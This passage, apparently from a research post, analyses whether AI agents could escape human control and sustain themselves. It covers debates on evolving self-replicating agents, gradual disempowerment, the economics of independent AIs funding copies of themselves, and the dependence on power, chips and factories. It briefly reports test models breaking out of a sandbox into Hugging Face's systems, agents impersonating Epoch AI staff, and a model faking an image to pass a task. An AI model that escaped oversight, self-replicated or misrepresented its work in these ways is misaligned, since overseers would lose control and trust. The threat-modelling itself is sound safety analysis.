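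Boudry also quotes the view that even a superintelligent AI would just wait for instructions. Readers of his essay responded by citing a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI can do this without wanting freedom, if breaking out helps with a task someone gave it.

Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answered that precaution can also kill. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He's right that the principle can't settle the matter without weighing the downsides of precaution. Yet he supports a ban on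 releasing self-replicating agents, which is the measure that matters most here, so the dispute makes little difference to it.

Neither side says how many years or generations away the danger is. Müller and colleagues point to the self-copying already seen in tests, which isn't yet evolution. In a further letter, Rana and Singh proposed that regulators use measurable thresholds to assess the "evolvability" of a whole agent system.

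The original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry's best argument about timing is his reply that the coronavirus's ancestors lived in wild animals for a very long time before the virus reached people. AI has had no such period in the wild, but an escaped AI would start with whatever skills in programming, hacking and earning money its developers had given it. Selection might only have to remove its obedience. At one generation a day, the 10% copying advantage in the earlier example would let a rare disobedient variant catch up with the obedient ones in about five months.

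### People who act on the AI's behalf

Boudry's defence assumes that people remain in charge of the AI they breed, but they might give up that role voluntarily. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) starts from the fact that today's language models have no fixed final goal and take on the goals of whoever is using them. Older theories predicted that an AI would protect itself and gather resources because both would help it reach its final goal, so they don't fit such models well.

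Estep answers that the people who control an AI already do these things for it. A company guards its model against theft and tampering, raises money for chips and electricity, and works to make the next version more capable, all to serve its own business. As the company delegates more of this work to the AI, Estep expects the AI to take on the same tendencies. He compares this to a self-driving system that learns from a human driver until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

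His main evidence comes from Anthropic. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But Anthropic's engineers still mostly direct and review that work.

A company's interest in protecting its AI also has limits. The company is protecting its business, and will retire a model once a successor does the job better. It can therefore keep a product line going for decades without letting any one model secure its own future.

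Estep is wary of rivalry between AI systems and suggests that merging the major ones into a coordinated global system might be safer. Merging them could end a dangerous race, but it would also remove the competition between suppliers that helps keep an AI replaceable by giving owners alternatives.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from AI companies to the whole of society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

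In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and, without large-scale redistribution, much of their power as customers. Businesses would increasingly serve whoever still had money, including businesses run by AI.

States could change in a similar way. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, so they can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave likewise. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers and police officers can refuse. State support for people who have lost their wages can worsen the imbalance, because the state gains leverage over them just as they lose their leverage over it.

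Competition pushes people to hand control to AI even if no AI seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't, and countries to face the same pressure from their rivals. The domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe offers no protection against this, because managers will more readily put an AI in charge of something important if it follows instructions well.

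Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Beliefs alone can change events, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. The expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before such AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

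Jedlička is right that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, and nobody has estimated how strong the resistance to it would be. The timing of that resistance probably matters a great deal, because workers can stop production by striking only while the company still needs them. People would therefore have the most power to slow the handover early on, when they might see the least reason to.

For some time, competition may mostly reward people who use AI well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. As long as mixed teams do best, the market keeps some people involved, but this ends once a team gets better or cheaper results by dropping its human members.

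### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Mixed teams might also become permanent. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this to the origin of complex cells, when two free-living microbes merged and began to reproduce as one. He thinks people and AI could begin a similar transition if society required everyone to carry an AI device and each child's device received its algorithms from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit AI as well as genes, so selection would act on the pair, favouring combinations that did well and making each partner more dependent on the other.

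Rainey illustrates this with two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, growing together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters used 30 of the communities to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain took over within 35 rounds. Both strains survived when they chose the communities with the most even mix, because selection on the group overcame the green strain's advantage.

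The experiment also suggests that something outside the partnership, such as this selector, would have to hold AI and people together, at least at first, because AI can multiply much faster than people. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years would take almost 900 years.

Commercial AI doesn't yet have the inheritance that Rainey requires, either. When a company updates everybody's assistant at once, children don't inherit a version particular to their family, so selection between families has no differences in AI to act on. Rainey and his colleague Hochberg returned to the subject in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), but the idea remains speculative, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* acknowledges. If humans and AI did become a single evolutionary individual,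 they would depend on each other, because neither could reproduce alone.

### Does delegated power amount to independence?

People often delegate decisions without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their practical influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Whether delegated power makes an AI independent therefore depends on who could take that power back, how long it would take and what they would lose by doing so.

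An AI that does all of a company's purchasing may control far more money than an escaped agent on a rented server, but the company can replace the purchasing AI within weeks. The escaped agent is more independent, although it's much weaker.

An AI that runs a country's electricity grid is a harder case. The government may have the legal right to switch it off but no engineers who can still run the grid by hand. Training new ones could take years, and the country couldn't go without power in the meantime, so the government could no longer use that right. The AI still isn't self-sufficient, because it needs people to make its chips and repair the power lines.

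The government might still be able to replace that AI with a competitor's, which would end its dependence on one system but not on AI. Competition can therefore produce an economy that no longer works without AI, even though each individual AI remains replaceable. This population of AIs has plenty of time to grow, because its owners pay for it and defend it. But the owners also decide which versions survive, so the population isn't independent as long as they can agree on what to replace and then replace it. If they come to rely on AI to choose and install each replacement, they could end up in control in name only.

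Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Those figures would show how much control people have handed to AI, but not how quickly they could take it back. A power company could find that out by running its grid for a week without AI.

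## Could an independent AI pay its way against better-funded rivals?

An independent AI might earn money lawfully by taking freelance jobs, selling a service online or running a shop. It can spend whatever is left after its running costs on improvements or more copies of itself.

### What a surplus buys

Suppose an AI earns $5,000 a month and spends $4,000. If it saved the remaining $1,000 each month, it would need almost two years to afford one $22,000 run of the self-editing Darwin Gödel Machine, and 667 years to afford the $8 million training run in the earlier example.

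Copies are cheaper. If a new copy needs one month's running costs in advance, this AI can afford one every four months. Once the copies pay for further copies, the population grows at a monthly rate equal to the surplus divided by the running costs, or 0.25, and doubles every 2.8 months. If each copy earned twice its running costs, the population would double every three weeks.

An independent AI's rivals have far more to spend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $8 million would last less than two hours. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year.

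### What freelance work would pay

The best measure of AI's earning power is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 240 completed projects, most of them from professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median price was $200 and the average was $632.60, and a professional took 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent attempts each project using the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

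In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. More than a third of all the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and about one in six included corrupted files.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

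A high success rate isn't enough for a profit, because the AI pays for every attempt and the client pays only for acceptable work. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and at $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. If an AI spent the whole cap each time, an accepted job would have to pay at least this much for the AI to break even:

| Success rate | At $50 per attempt | At $150 per attempt |
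|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 15.8% (mid-2026) | $316 | $949 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $121 | $363 |

With Fable 5.2's success rate and a cost of $150 per attempt, an AI would make money at the average price of $632.60 but lose money at the median of $200. If it did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would take in about $261 per attempt, or 1.7 times its costs. Manus did better on cheap projects, and its six or so successes were worth only $287 each on average. If Fable 5.2's successes were worth that little, it would take in $118 per attempt, less than the $150 cost. Actual revenue would probably fall between these figures, since a model that succeeds on 41% of projects can't be succeeding only on the easiest few. Many attempts would also cost less than the $150 cap.

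An independent AI could do better by choosing which jobs it takes. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates aren't lower on projects that take people longer. Models can finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours, and an AI could look for more jobs like these.

However, to choose well it would have to recognise when its work was good enough, and AI is still bad at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI that relied on such a judge would send clients a lot of bad work. That would hurt a newcomer with no reputation, which would be competing with experienced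 freelancers. Those who supplied the projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average.

The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. In November 2026, Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work at Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But those tasks don't include dealing with other people, which any business has to do.

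### When AI ran a shop

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of real businesses. It handled the technical setup for an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the AI to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The most informative trial is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages it. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card and told it to make a profit. Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna chose the products, set the prices, hired three employees and planned their shifts.

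People still did a lot of the work. The staff opened the shop and stocked the shelves. Andon Labs handled the permits and formally employed the workers, with guaranteed pay, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

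After five months, etailment reported that the shop had taken in about $20,000 and that its AI bill was about the same, so it would only have broken even if its premises, staff and stock had been free. etailment also reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained, while a month earlier Entrepreneur had reported that the shop had lost $62,000. Sales were too low for the shop to have recovered that much in a month, so one of the publications may have confused the money lost with the money left.

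The shop probably lost more than etailment's figures show. If it started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and ended with about $60,000, it spent about $60,000. Rent and the AI bill alone come to $57,500. That leaves about $2,500 for stock and five months of wages, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately. The shop therefore earned at most a third of what it cost to run.

Luna made some ordinary management mistakes, such as charging $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25 and approving time off that left the shop without staff. Other mistakes would matter in any business. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then forgot about it while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was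 still a good fit. An independent AI would have nobody to prompt it, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that agents often fail to act without prompting.

Early results can also be misleading. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks of a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona. Andon Labs supplied the lease and budget, as it did for Luna's shop. That shop also looked promising after two weeks. In *On Running a Real Business*, written when the shop was 13 days old, Luna reported growing revenue but warned that novelty would bring customers in only once.

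A shop is expensive for an AI to run. An AI that sold only software would avoid rent and most wages, but it would still have to pay for the model, and that cost alone used up all of Luna's sales revenue.

### How long a profit margin lasts

Even a profitable AI would soon face cheaper competitors. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5 scored 70.5% on a coding test at $17.32 per task, while the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23. An AI that still spent $17.32 per task would have struggled to compete.

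Suppose an AI earns five times its running costs. If the price of its work falls 13-fold a year while its costs stay fixed, its income will equal its costs after *t* years, where 13ᵗ = 5. This gives *t* = ln 5 / ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.5 months.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. The margin would last for different times at these rates:

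| Yearly fall in price | Income starts at twice costs | Income starts at five times costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 7.1 months | 16.5 months |
| 13-fold | 3.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 24.5-fold | 2.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 1,000-fold | 1.2 months | 2.8 months |

The AI with the fivefold margin would earn a surplus of about 11 months' running costs over its 7.5 profitable months. At Luna's running cost of $4,000 a month, that would be about $45,000, enough for two runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

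Spending the surplus on copies could have a much larger effect. If each new copy again costs one month's running costs and starts earning at once, a population with a fivefold margin would grow about 70,000-fold before the margin disappeared. With a threefold margin it would grow about 70-fold, and with a twofold margin only fourfold. These figures assume unlimited demand and no shutdowns. In practice, tens of thousands of copies selling the same service would drive down its price. Still, 7.5 months could be plenty of time for a very profitable AI to multiply, while a barely profitable one would hardly grow. Current AI appears much closer to the second case, based on the evidence from freelance work and the shop.

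However, the price of work may fall more slowly than the price of AI. As long as clients still hire people for a job, an AI can charge slightly less than a person and keep the difference between its fee and its costs. Its margin might last for years, then collapse when a rival AI enters the same market. New kinds of work also appear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. An AI could stay ahead of falling prices by continually moving to newer work, but it would need new abilities.

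### Switching to a newer model

The most obvious way to gain abilities and cut costs is to download a better open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail by up to a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

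If costs fall 13-fold a year, an AI three months behind the leaders would pay about 1.9 times as much as they do for the same ability. It would pay 3.6 times as much if it were six months behind, and 13 times as much if it were a year behind. These figures are a rough guide, because open-weight models are sometimes the cheapest way to do a task. An AI that kept upgrading would face a roughly constant disadvantage instead of a growing one, so the 7.5-month limit would no longer apply.

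An independent AI would still have to make a profit despite that disadvantage. Suppose, as a guess, that an open-weight model in late 2026 could match the 15.8% that Fable 5 scored on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026, and that each attempt cost it $50. It would earn about twice its costs if the projects it completed paid the average price, and slightly less than its costs if they paid as little as the ones Manus completed.

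Rivals with the same model could also have lower costs. A large hosting company can buy chips and electricity in bulk, so it can sell the model's output for less than an AI on rented servers could. The independent AI would therefore need something the model doesn't provide, such as loyal customers or a specialised skill.

The supply of open-weight models isn't guaranteed either. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by training it on the output of Fable 5, a technique called distillation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. If developers stopped publishing their best models, an independent AI would be left with an ageing model.

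An AI that upgraded to a newer model would keep its money, customers, instructions and memories, along with the code around the model, but it would replace the model itself. This raises the question of how much of the original AI would survive. What it kept could be enough for the business to continue, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's code also worked well with a newer model.

Evolution is much less continuous when an AI upgrades to a new model. Most of an AI's abilities and habits are in its weights, and an upgrade replaces those weights with ones a developer has trained. Adapters are usually lost too, because they fit only the model they were made for. If selection had gradually made the old model less obedient, the new one would start with whatever obedience its developer had given it. It might even refuse to follow the instructions it inherited.

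There may be little time for such changes to build up between upgrades. In the earlier example, with one generation a day, a variant with a 10% copying advantage took about five months to catch up with its rivals. Kimi K3 was available by July 2026, and K3.1 Pro had replaced it as the best open-weight model by early December. An independent AI could keep its old weights and let them keep evolving, but it would lose its profit margin as prices fell. If it upgraded, companies would still be choosing the traits of its most important part, its weights.

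### A forecast for November 2026

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario Ånestrand published in May 2025 as a variation on *AI 2027*, the first AIs to copy themselves without human oversight appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 independent AIs. About 70% work to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

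Growing from one copy in early July to 100,000 in mid-November would take 16.6 doublings, or one every eight days. If the AIs paid for this growth themselves, and setting up each new copy cost as much as running one for a month, they would have to earn about 3.6 times their running costs. Ånestrand assumes that many start with money from the people who deploy them. If 1,000 copies started this way, the population would need to double only every three weeks and earn about twice its running costs.

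Nobody has publicly documented a population of independent AIs near that size. The agents on iLands come close in number, but they were on one company's own platform. The recorded break-ins were much more limited. In October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems also came from a test. Neither incident is evidence of an AI that supports itself and multiplies.

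Some independent AIs may have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 would be hard to miss if a fifth of them were attacking computer systems.

Other parts of the scenario hold up better. Open-weight models did come close to the best closed ones in 2026, and Kimi K3 ranked fourth on a leading index that summer. Ånestrand also expected independent AIs to improve only through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better surrounding code, which fits what they could afford. In the scenario, a stolen model called Agent-2 becomes widely available in early 2027 and replaces most of the existing AIs within a month. The population of independent AIs reaches about a million, but few of the original models survive.

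The missing population of independent AIs doesn't by itself show that they can't make money. Perhaps few people tried to release them, or the models refused to act alone. But low profits would explain the absence well, because 70% of Ånestrand's AIs exist to earn money and people would have little reason to deploy those at a loss.

That could change quickly. If an open-weight model matched Fable 5.2's 41.3% in 2027 at $50 per attempt, it would earn about five times its costs at the average price in the Remote Labor Index. But clients paid those prices to people, mostly in the five years before October 2025. Anyone else with the same model could bid for the same jobs, so prices would probably fall.

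## What human work would machines have to replace to sustain themselves?

An AI that covers its costs still depends on people, because most of its money goes to companies whose staff produce electricity, chips and spare parts. It could become self-sufficient only if machines did all of that work. Machines already do some of it, such as restarting a frozen server, but jobs such as repairing the equipment in a chip factory still take experienced engineers.

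### Electricity

Without people, the power supply would probably fail first. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, gives a detailed estimate of how soon. Una, who wrote it, drew on many months in power-plant control rooms.

A coal plant's bunkers hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of fuel, so someone has to keep pushing coal onto the conveyor with a bulldozer. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Without workers, Una expected many coal plants to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would run for one to three days, until the pipelines lost pressure. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants days or weeks. But the grid would collapse before the longest-lasting plants stopped, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain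 on the others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) gives the same limit for plants that need a continuous supply of fuel. It adds that most emergency diesel generators would last only a day or two with nobody to refuel them and check the oil.

Una assumed that coal supplied 51% of American electricity, but its share is now far smaller. Both estimates are also for a grid that nobody is running. An AI could answer the alarms and balance the grid, which would put it closer to Una's second case, in which operators have some warning and could split the grid into separate islands, cutting off some areas to save others. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. When that fuel ran out, an AI would need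 machines to mine and deliver coal, or to refuel reactors.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed which workers utilities considered essential. The New York Power Authority had 82 control-room operators live at work, according to Electricity Forum's *Power Sector COVID-19 Strategy*. The industry's research institute, EPRI, found that power plants also considered maintenance crews, chemistry staff and fuel handlers essential. AI could probably take over the control rooms well before robots could do the maintenance.

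A small AI population might not need the public grid. According to National Geographic, solar panels or wind turbines with batteries and automatic controls could power a community for days, weeks or possibly years with little human control.

### Cooling and repairs

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat. Automatic controls run the pumps and fans that remove that heat, while people clean the filters, treat the water and replace worn parts.

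The computers need attention far more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI. Unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. About 78% of the interruptions involved confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A single faulty GPU could force the whole job to restart.

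Software can already deal with many of these faults. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a group of 504 newer GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. For most of the error codes it lists, the remedy was to restart a program, reset a GPU or reboot a server. When training stopped, the system could keep retrying automatically, typically every 11 minutes, which worked in 4 of 12 cases, while manual recovery worked in 12.5% of cases. Other faults still took engineers a long time to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from seven servers, with investigations that lasted from several hours to several days.

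Physical repairs are rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on 128 second-hand GPUs over one year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or reset. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

A data centre might go for years without repairs. Microsoft sealed one in a container filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed for two years from June 2018. Its servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The engineers suspected that it helped to use nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to have nobody bumping into the equipment. They hoped that such centres could run for up to ten years with no one on site, though each would lose capacity as servers failed.

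Robots could do the repairs if engineers designed the hardware for them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a one-megawatt data centre in orbit, built from modules that robots can swap. It would need about 400 standard operations a year, taking 560 to 700 hours of robot work. Only about 70 of those operations would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned upgrades. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt centre would keep 64 to 80 robots busy around the clock. It would also need about 6,600 tonnes of parts and supplies a year, all from Earth.

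### How long would the chips last?

Estimates of how quickly AI chips fail differ widely. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov starts from the 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures that Meta recorded during those 54 days. The failures equal 1.34% of the 16,384 GPUs, or about 9% a year.

If 9% of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91ᵗ. Half are left when 0.91ᵗ = 0.5, which gives *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, or about 7.3 years.

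This could be too pessimistic, because many of the chips that interrupted Meta's training probably worked again after a reset. But chips may also fail more often as they age. If the rate doubled to 18% after the third year, half the stock would be gone in just over five years. Shilov also reports that an unnamed Google architect thinks data-centre GPUs last only one to three years.

The blogger Goedecke doubts that GPUs wear out so fast. He cites a claim that a university cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, and he found no sign that the Summit supercomputer needed a second set of its 27,000 GPUs between 2018 and 2024. His other example, the Titan supercomputer, is weaker support for his view. Titan's full records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, but it had room for only 19,200, so its operators must have fitted at least 10,800 replacements, or about 8% of the machine each year,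 though some may have been precautionary. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs in a cleaned set of records had a first failure in nearly seven years, which suggests a failure rate of about 3.5% a year.

| Yearly loss | Basis for the figure | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | GPU and memory faults in Meta's training | 7.3 years |
| 6.25% | All parts replaced in *DumpsterCluster*, per GPU | 10.7 years |
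| 3.7% | The university cluster that Goedecke cites | 18 years |

Even the shortest time in the table is about 2,700 times as long as the one day that Una expected the grid to last. By the time the power failed, a stock of a million chips would have lost only about 260. An AI that suddenly lost all human help would therefore run out of electricity long before it ran out of chips.

With its own power supply, an independent AI would have several years to find a source of new chips. It could extend that time by keeping half its chips in storage. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the spares would keep the other half at full strength for about 11 years, provided that they didn't deteriorate in storage and a robot could install them. More efficient software could also make up for lost chips. If all the chips were running, half would fail in about 7.3 years, but the surviving half could run as many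 copies of the AI as the full stock did at the start if each copy by then needed only half as much computing.

### Making new chips

Making an advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. Machines perform most of these steps and carry the silicon wafers from one to the next. People maintain the machines, trace defects and adjust the process when too many chips fail tests.

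Making the machines that produce chips is much less automated. The leading chip factories rely on the Dutch company ASML for machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each one has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and skilled teams assemble and test it. Some of what those teams know isn't written down, a problem that also comes up in the debate between Cotra and Lee.

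Chip factories also need extremely pure silicon, gases and chemicals. Computers control most of the plants that refine them, but people start the plants up, take samples, replace corroded pipes and respond to leaks. Further up the supply chain, some large iron-ore mines use driverless trucks and drills, which staff supervise from a city hundreds of kilometres away, but mechanics still repair the trucks and crews handle explosives. People also load lorries and sail the cargo ships that carry materials between these places.

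Some of these links can be indispensable even though they make up a small share of economic output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts mining at only about 1% of the output of an automated economy, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. But a chip factory would still produce nothing without silicon, however little the silicon cost.

### NASA's self-copying factory

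In the summer of 1980, NASA brought 65 scientists, engineers and other specialists to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the organisers had planned to avoid the controversial subject of machines that copy themselves, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it. Four participants formed a team to design a factory that could reproduce on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results.

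The factory would begin as a 100-ton "seed". Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements. Workshops would turn these into parts, which other robots would assemble into more machinery under a roof of solar panels. The team set a target of 100 tons of new factory a year, enough for one complete copy.

The team's central problem was closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can produce. Freitas and Zachary (1981) add information, since a factory that needs instructions from Earth isn't fully independent. They also point out that the factory has to make every part in large enough quantities and fast enough.

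Closure is hard to reach because filling one gap can create others. Suppose the factory can't make its own ball bearings, so the designers add a grinding machine. The factory may not be able to make some of that machine's parts, which then join the list of parts it still needs to be able to make. If each part on the list adds an average of *r* new parts, and *r* is less than one, the list eventually grows to 1/(1 − *r*) times its original length. If *r* is one or more, the list never stops growing. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, and to 100,000 if *r* is 0.99.

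The machines in today's world economy, with people to run them, can make all the machines it uses. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still do this.

Companies that automate on purpose start with an industry that already makes all its own parts, so they only have to replace the workers. An AI that instead became independent by breaking away with a few servers would have to take over much of that industry or build a far smaller one that still makes everything it needs.

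### The last few per cent

Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. They compared three mixtures of materials: one based on American industry, one on general consumption of raw materials, and one for the lunar factory, which the team had designed to use common elements.

| Mixture | Elements | Soil for full closure, per kg |
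|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| General consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. Almost all the digging beyond that was to get the rarest elements. A factory with the American mixture would have to process about 300,000 tons of soil to copy its 100-ton seed, compared with 4,500 tons for the lunar design. Lunar soil is a poor source of some elements, so these figures don't apply to mines on Earth, but they show how much a designer can gain by avoiding rare materials.

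Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. Engineers called the missing items "vitamin parts", because a factory needs them in small amounts and can't make them itself. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Since these parts are light, a lunar base could import them. At 96% closure, every ton of imports would support 25 tons of new factory.

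Without imports, the same factory couldn't complete any new robots once its stock of vitamin parts ran out. Chips, for example, make up a tiny share of a robot's weight, but its motors and limbs are useless without them.

A stockpile only delays the problem, and faster growth uses it up sooner. Suppose each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of vitamin parts, and the factory starts with 4,000 tons. That is enough for 1,000 copies, or about ten doublings. A stockpile twice as large would allow only one more doubling.

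Freitas and Merkle explain that the NASA team proposed to start with assembly and work backwards. In the first stage, robot arms would put together more arms and a computer from ready-made modules, such as circuit boards and joints. In the second, they would start from chips, motors, bearings and gears. They would not build the machines that make such parts until the third. Frosch had thought the development might take a decade or so, but NASA's next leadership didn't fund it.

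Assembly is also where unattended factories have made the most progress. In 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant in which robots would build other robots. It planned to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. FANUC's robots have since reportedly built other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. The plant has a high level of automation but not of closure, because it would stop without deliveries of chips, metal and other supplies.

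A Japanese government study in the 1970s imagined a factory in which ten people did the work of about 750. Automating 98.7% of the jobs would transform the factory's costs, but the factory couldn't run for long without the remaining ten people.

Binder thinks that a few tasks machines can't do would hardly slow an automated economy. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other jobs could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good argument about growth while people are available, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has to manage without them, because the one task nobody was doing would limit its output.

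### Robots in late 2026

Robots would have to do most of the remaining physical work. They are already fairly cheap. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour.

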